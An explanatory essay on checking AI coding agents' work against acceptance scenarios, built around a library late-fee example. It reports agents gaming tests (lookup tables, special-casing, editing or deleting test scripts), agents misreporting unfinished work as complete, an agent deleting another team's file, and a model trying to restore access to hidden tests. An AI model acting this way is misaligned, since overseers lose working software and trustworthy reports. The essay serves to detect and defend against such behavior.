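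The tests did improve the behavior of the table. Without them, agents missed 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviors, and the unit tests they wrote themselves couldn't check how the table responds to a mouse or keyboard. Claude also worked longer when it could run the browser tests, taking 65 to 221 minutes instead of 17 to 27. But in those runs it stopped writing its own tests and left out the file that programmers need to publish the library, even in the four runs where the demo used the library properly.

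The same thing could happen to a library that wanted one fee function for all five of its branches. If every scenario uses the returns desk screen at the main branch, an agent could put the calculation in that screen's code and leave the shared function empty. The scenarios would pass, but the other four branches would have no fee calculation they could use.

Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, because a correct library would also have passed every test. They consider two explanations: the agents knew that the tests covered only part of the job and aimed at them anyway, or they didn't notice that the tests left some of it out. One agent's plan to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" supports the first explanation. Several final messages described a complete library that the code didn't contain, but the agents could have written those out of either confusion or dishonesty.

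The study covers only one task, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is. The warning may have helped Claude, which used its library properly in all three runs that included the warning. But three runs per condition are too few to be sure, and the researchers changed other instructions at the same time.

### How often do current models cheat?

Rates for newer models come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. (A scenario here is a test situation, not a Given-When-Then example.) InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports some of the rates below.

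| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of model clearly matters, but these aren't rates of gaming acceptance tests. Gray Swan also counts agents that cross a boundary or reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared, and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That is a serious fault, but it is little evidence of whether the same agent would fake a fee function. An agent with a low rate on this benchmark could also still build database features that don't work together, because that involves no tampering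 and crosses no boundary.

### Why were scenarios safer with people?

A human programmer can read, run and edit the scenarios, and ATDD tells programmers to work until the scenarios pass. Shore still felt accused of fraud when customers suspected his programmers of faking results. He had several reasons to expect honesty from his team, and some of them apply to agents better than others.

His programmers had talked to the customers and knew which rules the examples illustrated, while an agent may have only the file. This shared context protects against misunderstanding, but it can't be the whole explanation. Ma and colleagues' agents had the information they needed, including the complete original program and a written request for a reusable library, but most of those that ran the tests left part of the library unused.

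Programmers also usually have to live with their code. A developer who returns the agreed fees from a table has to extend it when the next slice brings new scenarios, and will soon find it easier to write the real calculation. An agent often starts each task with no memory of the last one. But having to build on its own work doesn't seem to be enough to make an agent keep its code easy to change, since the code in Orlanski and colleagues' experiment still got harder to change in most runs.

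People also lose this incentive when they can hand over the program and leave. Meyer's contractor, whose program handled little beyond its 15 test cases, presumably didn't have to maintain it. Shore's programmers sat with their customers and expected to be there for the next release.

A programmer who fakes a result also risks being caught and damaging their career. An agent has no career to lose, but the company that developed it has a reputation to protect, so public comparisons like Gray Swan's give the company a reason to reduce cheating. Within a project, rejecting one agent's work may do little to deter the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had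 rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

Vaid also found that the behavior carried over to new problems. On a fresh task with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen nothing. A human team can also pass on bad habits, but it can teach newcomers that nobody fakes a test, and colleagues will probably object if a newcomer does.

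Concern for reputation deters people from cheating on a test only while they think someone will notice. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which became public in 2015, software in diesel cars detected the official test and controlled emissions properly only while it was running. The engineers and managers risked their careers and the company's reputation. *ImpossibleBench* would classify this method as special-casing.

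The last protection is the habit of generalizing. Beck's programmers return a constant only as a step toward a rule. Agents seem to have much of this habit, since deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench and Codex wrote a real C compiler before the fake one. The habit is weaker for requirements that span several features or concern how the program is organized. Ma and colleagues say a competent engineer would try a page component in a browser without being told to. None of their agents working without the tests did this, and the one that considered it decided its unit tests were enough.

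That comparison is with what engineers ought to do. None of the three studies gave the same tasks to people, so nobody knows how large the gap would be for a human team building a database from a specification and 15 visible tests. People under a deadline would probably leave some combinations untested too.

Even if an agent reliably writes code that generalizes, the process that selects among its results can discard that code. Codex wrote a real compiler that passed 43% of the held-out tests, but the search procedure discarded it for one that passed none. Training may apply the same pressure earlier, because rewarding a model for passing tests can reinforce whatever passes them. Ma and colleagues leave open whether this explains their agents' behavior. Human programmers might produce similar results if their company paid them for each passing scenario and never used the software.

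## Which checks still work when the agent can see the scenarios?

When an agent could aim at the scenarios, a team needs other evidence before it accepts a slice. Suppose all four late-fee scenarios pass, but the work has one of these faults:

- **Lookup table:** the fee function only looks up the four agreed fees.
- **Empty check:** the step definition for "Then she owes…" no longer compares anything.
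- **Wrong place:** the calculation exists only in the code for the main branch's returns screen, so the other branches can't use it.
- **Wrong rule:** the librarian approved a scenario that says 0.20 for the third day, and the program charges that.

| Check | Lookup table | Empty check | Wrong place | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenarios | Caught | Wrong fees caught, if these scenarios have their own step definitions | Missed if they use the same screen | Caught only if their author knows the rule |
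| Altering the code | A hint at most | Caught | Caught if the shared function contains any code | Missed |
| Altering the scenarios | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Protected test files | Missed | Prevented | Missed | Missed |
| Independent tester | Caught | Wrong fees caught | Caught only by testing the shared function | Caught only by asking about the third day |
| Inspecting the code | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
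| A person using the slice | Caught if they try other days | Wrong fees caught, if they try those days | Missed at the main branch | Caught if they try the third day |

### Scenarios outside the codebase

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, has built its development process on held-out scenarios. Its AI team started in July 2025 and now forbids people to write or review code. McCarthy recounts in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026) that the agents didn't get far until the team added tests, and that the agents then took shortcuts such as `return true`. An agent with access to a test could also rewrite it to match the code. The team therefore switched to scenarios that each follow a user from start to finish, and it often keeps them outside the codebase.

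A language model judges the results. Much of StrongDM's software contains language models and may behave differently on each run, so the team replaced pass and fail with "satisfaction", the share of runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. If the team ran 20 scenarios 50 times each and the judge approved 940 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction would be 94%. Agents built working imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs, so the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them.

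Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares this to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but works well. He is less convinced by the price. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer, or about $20,000 a month.

McCarthy's post reports neither satisfaction scores nor the number of defects that reached customers, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of model writes the code and judges it, so both may miss the same fault. It also asks who is liable when software fails and no person has read the code. In *Building Attractor*, an online discussion of the announcement, a reader spent a few minutes with code that StrongDM had released and found errors that the program silently ignored, as well as an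 800-line function. A member of the team replied that agents would work on these problems. Held-out scenarios could easily miss an ignored error, because the program behaves normally until the error occurs.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared held-out tests with a model judge. They gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI 154 hard programming-contest problems and removed 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. The agents could read, run and edit the rest. Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were reward hacks, three took shortcuts that fell short of a general solution, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case.

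The held-out tests also missed some shortcuts. Three of Claude's programs passed every test without solving the problem in general, because the test cases for that problem were poorly distributed. The judge, GPT-5, was given only the problem and the finished program. Where the tests matched the problem statement, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed no known case of hacking. Held-out tests therefore added little beyond the judge, although the comparison rests on only 12 confirmed cases.

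Spotting a cheat in a short contest program is fairly easy. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten newer models the harder task of judging whether a finished change to a real project was correct. Each model reviewed 2,180 changes, half of them wrong, and the models were right 53% of the time on average. The lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes, while the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. A model judge might well spot the library's lookup table but approve a cap that starts at 40 days, whereas a held-out scenario for 30 days would catch both.

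Held-out cases also expose code that only looks finished. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents asked to build other agents fitted their work to the visible cases, and some delivered code that looked complete but did nothing when run. Giving them more visible cases changed the scores, but results on the held-out cases stayed low.

### What ten passes prove

Suppose the library's program charges the wrong fee for a share *p* of all late returns. The librarian picks *m* late returns at random and works out the right fees by hand, and the agent knows nothing about them. The program gets all of them right with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

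> *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*)

If every scenario passes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26% for 10 scenarios, 9.5% for 30 and 4.9% for 60. A program that failed on more than 26% of late returns would pass ten randomly chosen ones less than 5% of the time. The librarian would need 299 passes and no failures to bring the bound below 1%.

A developer writing for freeCodeCamp tried to stop a language model from inventing documentation, and marked the fix "HUMAN-VERIFIED" after seeing no inventions in five answers. Five passes put the upper bound on the failure rate at 45%. In a later, harder test, the model properly declined to answer only 66.7% of the time. That is a failure rate of 33.3%, which the five clean answers did not rule out.

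The formula works only if the scenarios are a fair sample of real use. Even then, it only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, so rare faults can remain. If the cap wrongly starts at 40 days, only books returned 26 to 39 days late get the wrong fee. If these make up 1 in 100 late returns, 60 random scenarios would miss the fault 55% of the time. A single hand-picked scenario for 26 days would find it, but hand-picked scenarios don't give an estimate of the failure rate. Running the same scenario many times, as StrongDM does, shows how reliably the software handles that situation, but not how it handles situations that no scenario covers.

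The bound also assumes that the agent gets one attempt. A program that fails on 26% of late returns has a 5% chance of passing ten random scenarios. If an agent keeps submitting different programs that are equally bad, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the first ten will pass. The team can reduce that to 5% by allowing each of the ten attempts only a 0.5% chance of passing, which means replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.005.

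| Scenarios, all passed | Upper bound, one attempt | Upper bound, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 41% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 16% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 8.5% |

This correction holds only if the agent learns only that the whole batch failed. If it learns which scenarios failed, it can patch those cases one by one, and the formula no longer applies. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that made 128 calls to a hidden grader, trying different settings for its program and keeping those that scored best. According to StrongDM's *Core Philosophy*, the company's development loop runs until the held-out scenarios pass, so those scenarios also become a target, even if the agent never reads them.

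But agents do better work with this feedback. *BackendForge* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on building 56 web services from written specifications. Without this feedback, DeepSeek V4 Pro built 2 services that passed every hidden test. It built 7 when it could check whether its current version passed, though after a failure it learned only whether the problem came while building, starting or testing the service. The feedback and the final score came from the same hidden tests, so some of the gain could come from fitting the code to those tests.

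Cuadron and Gupta's evidence is more convincing. Their agents worked through 280 chains of 20 requests from real projects' histories, and hidden tests checked the code after each request. Agents that weren't told the results completed 51% of the chains. Agents that received the message "verification failed" and had one chance to repair each failed request completed 59%. Requests that followed a successful repair failed no more often than requests that followed work needing no repair. Each request had its own tests, so the agents must have repaired more than the cases that triggered the message.

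A team can get both benefits by splitting its held-out scenarios into two batches. The team gives the agent the results from one batch and runs the other only once, when the agent reports it has finished. If the program fails that final batch and the agent tries again, the team needs new scenarios for the next final check.

### Does the next slice test the last one?

When a team works in slices, the agent builds slice 1 before the team writes the scenarios for slice 2. Most of those scenarios still can't serve as held-out tests of slice 1, because they request new behavior and a correct slice 1 should fail them.

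The library's team added three scenarios after slice 1. The 3-day scenario passed immediately, so it tested the old work. It would have failed if the agent had stopped at `return 100`. The 2-day and 40-day scenarios would fail either way, but with different amounts. A correct slice 1 charges 0.40 and 8.00, whereas the constant gives 1.00 both times. A team can use this evidence if it writes down how it expects each new scenario to fail before running it.

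Later scenarios also test earlier features when they combine them with new ones, for example by renewing an overdue book. Somebody has to write such combinations deliberately. Feng and colleagues included them in their staged benchmark, and had different authors write the tests and the reference program in separate workspaces.

A team can't rely on later slices to fix an early mistake. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from clean code. Without feedback, agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. Cuadron and Gupta therefore advise trying a feature before asking for another that depends on it.

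Fresh examples of the finished slice are a better test than the next slice's scenarios. After slice 3, the librarian could calculate the fees for ten late returns from last month's records in a few minutes. For a compiler or a database, working out the right answers could take longer than building the slice. Property-based tests avoid some of that work, and an agent that can see the property still can't predict which inputs the test will generate.

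### Breaking the code or the scenario on purpose

A team can also check its tests by planting small faults in the program, which is called mutation testing. Each altered program is a mutant, and it survives if the tests still pass. Changing `<=` to `<` in the correct fee function, for example, makes the program charge 0.40 for a book 2 days late, so the 2-day scenario fails, as it should.

A test can run a line of code without checking what it does. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes a dashboard for which an agent wrote both the code and the tests. In one file, the tests ran every statement, but 13 mutants survived. A large acceptance test happened to call the file's functions without checking their results. The developer warns that acceptance tests often check few results and so create a false sense of security.

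People write weak tests too. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports that tests written by people caught 57% of mutants, compared with 75% for Claude's tests, 65% for Cursor's and 55% for Codex's. About 14% of the tests by people, Claude and Cursor checked nothing useful, compared with 8% of Codex's.

The freeCodeCamp author's tool, spec-verify, makes one mutant for each Given-When-Then criterion by finding an assumption behind the criterion and putting the corresponding mistake back into the code. For the library, it might make the first 2 days always free, so that the third day costs 0.20. If the 3-day test still passed, the tool would mark the test as vacuous and would not count the work as done.

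Mutation testing is a much weaker check of whether the program follows the rule. If the agent has written a lookup table, changing any of its four agreed fees makes a scenario fail, so the tests look strong. But no scenario fails when the 0 that the table returns for all other days is changed, because no scenario uses that value. Someone who investigated this surviving mutant would find that those days were untested, but a team that looked only at the overall score could easily miss it.

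Mutation testing is also slow. A suite that takes 50 minutes would need three and a half days to check 100 mutants one after another. The dashboard's developer ran mutation tests only occasionally and on parts that had changed. Egashira and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 5, whose tests caught the most planted faults, also made mutants to check its own tests more often than the other agents did. This is only a correlation, but a team could easily ask its agent to do the same.

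Changing a scenario is simpler than changing the code, and Martin's SwarmForge does both. Changing "Then she owes 1.00" to 1.01 should make the scenario fail. If it still passes, the step definition isn't checking the amount. Changing "5 days late" to "10 days late" while keeping the fee at 1.00 should also make the scenario fail. With `return 100` it would still pass, which would expose the hard-coded fee. This change wouldn't expose the lookup table, which charges nothing for 10 days and so fails as expected.

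The library's four scenarios contain eight numbers, so changing each number once takes only eight runs. However, some altered scenarios should still pass, and somebody who knows the rule has to recognize them. For example, the late fee is 5.00 whether a book is 40 or 41 days late.

### Locking the tests

A team can make the scenarios read-only, or run a clean copy of them somewhere the agent can't access. Cuadron and Gupta ran their hidden tests in a separate container that received only the code the agent had saved. The team also has to protect the step definitions and the program that runs the tests.

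In *CoHARL* (2026), a model proposed changes to the software that connects a coding agent to its tools and tasks. In one set of trials, an automatic gate rejected all six proposals because each tried to restore access to hidden tests. Six proposals are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show why a team shouldn't let an agent change the software that enforces its restrictions.

*ImpossibleBench* showed that locking the test files does not stop an agent from writing code that special-cases the tests. Flagging edits to test files also misses such code, and it can flag an agent that hasn't cheated. In EvilGenie, Gemini deleted the test script five times, but only after its program had passed. Once, it also edited the script to remove the time limit, although its solution was correct.

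Locking scenarios causes some delay when one needs to change, because a person has to approve the change. If the agent writes new step definitions, somebody should check them before they are locked, for instance by altering the scenario's values.

### A tester who didn't write the code

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) measured how much a separate tester improves fault detection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications and wrote its own tests. A second instance of the same model, which was not given the builder's conversation or tests, wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the program and added more. Over five runs, the builder's tests caught 85.1% of 46 planted faults, and the separate tester's caught 95.4%.

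The builder's programs contained no known faults, so the study can't show how well a separate tester catches an agent's real mistakes. The extra faults the separate tester caught were mostly in behavior that the builder had implemented correctly but never tested. For example, one service used a key to stop a retried payment from going through twice. The key had to belong to the user rather than to one login session. The builder got this right, but a later change could have broken it without failing any of the builder's tests.

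GPT-5.5, a tester from another company, caught only 85.1% of the faults. Because this comparison covers only one pair of models, the lower score may reflect GPT-5.5's ability rather than a drawback of using different models. But the result doesn't support the idea that a second company's model is automatically a better check.

The tests written before the tester saw the code were more useful. They alone caught a fault in 27 cases, compared with 7 for the tests written afterwards. Writing them also exposed gaps in the specification, such as whether an empty key was valid. Neither the builder nor a tester that started with the code raised these questions. The tester plays a similar role in a three amigos meeting, although here the questions came after the builder had finished.

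The separate tester used about 126,000 tokens per service. Only 0.7% of its tests wrongly rejected correct behavior, but one bad test can block a release. If such errors were independent, a suite of 100 tests would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one. After Sion and April fixed an error in how their system ran the tests, the tester would still have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs.

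The builder therefore needs a way to dispute a failure. In the study, it received the input, the result and the requirement it had broken, but not the test code, and it could object. It once correctly objected that the researchers' system was calling the tests without the values they needed. Hiding the test code also makes the tests harder to target.

### Looking inside, and trying it out

Some faults don't change what a user sees. The library's team could check its shared fee function by switching it off and rerunning the scenarios, as Ma and colleagues did with their agents' code. If every scenario still passes, the screens must be getting their fees from somewhere else. This check also catches code that looks complete but does nothing, which someone reading the code might miss.

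Teams can automate part of the inspection. The dashboard's developer wrote rules about which folders could use code from which others. The agent broke the rules a handful of times and corrected itself after the checking tool reported the violations. Such rules cover only file names and connections between files. A model with detailed instructions for reviewing the program's structure found subtler problems. For example, code that gave mock data to users who weren't logged in was in a module meant only for connecting the program's parts. A second run of the review found an issue that the first had missed.

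Neither kind of inspection can show that the librarian approved the wrong fee. To discover that, she has to use the slice, preferably with a case that nobody chose for the tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly argues for manual review, which can find problems that generated tests are unlikely to expose. It cites a 2024 study of one agent's apparent successes on a well-known benchmark, which found that the solution had leaked to the agent in about a third of them and that the tests were too weak in nearly another third.

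When something looks wrong, the librarian should describe it to the agent. For two of the models Cuadron and Gupta tested, one round of feedback naming the failing tests led to about as many repairs as three rounds of "verification failed". A description such as "A book 26 days late shows 5.20, but the most we charge is 5.00" gives the agent much more information than "verification failed".

The person checking the work doesn't have to be certain. When the researchers wrongly rejected one in ten correct pieces of work, the share of projects the agents completed fell by at most 2 percentage points. Rejecting half of the correct work removed most of the benefit of checking.

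This check mainly takes the librarian's time, and she can't try everything again after each slice. The team can turn each mistake she finds into a scenario in the regression suite. The agent can then see that scenario, so she should use different cases the next time she tries the software.

### What the agent loses when the team hides scenarios

If the team hides the 3-day scenario and the agent has only the original rule, the agent has to guess between 0.20 and 0.60. A wrong guess would look like poor programming, even though the team caused it by withholding a decision.

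Sion and April had this problem in a pilot with 20 short programming tasks. The builder failed the hidden tests on only one task, where the tests required behavior that the task description didn't specify.

Guo and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by having a model check every proposed hidden test against the written specification. The model rejected 113 tests, most often because they checked for something the specification didn't support or relied on details it left out. For example, if someone deletes an item that doesn't exist, one service might return an error and another might treat the deletion as successful. A hidden test should accept either behavior unless the specification requires one of them.

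Fair hidden tests can still be hard. When Guo and colleagues added 640 tests that had passed this review to their initial 7,250, the share of services on which GPT-5.5 passed every test fell from 55.4% to 28.6%.

Hiding the tests also gives the agent less information about why its code failed, which is why agents in *ImpossibleBench* completed fewer ordinary tasks when the tests were hidden. In one of the BackendForge runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro received nine reports that its service had failed, found no other fix to try, and submitted the service still failing.

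The team can avoid much of this loss by showing the agent every decision and hiding only further examples of those decisions. The library's four scenarios should stay visible, along with the rule in words. The fees for 1, 10, 25, 26 and 39 days follow from them, so the team can hide those without withholding anything the agent needs. But in a scenario with two overdue books, the rule as written allows a total of either 5.00 or 6.00, so the librarian has to decide which is right, and the agent has to know her answer before it starts.
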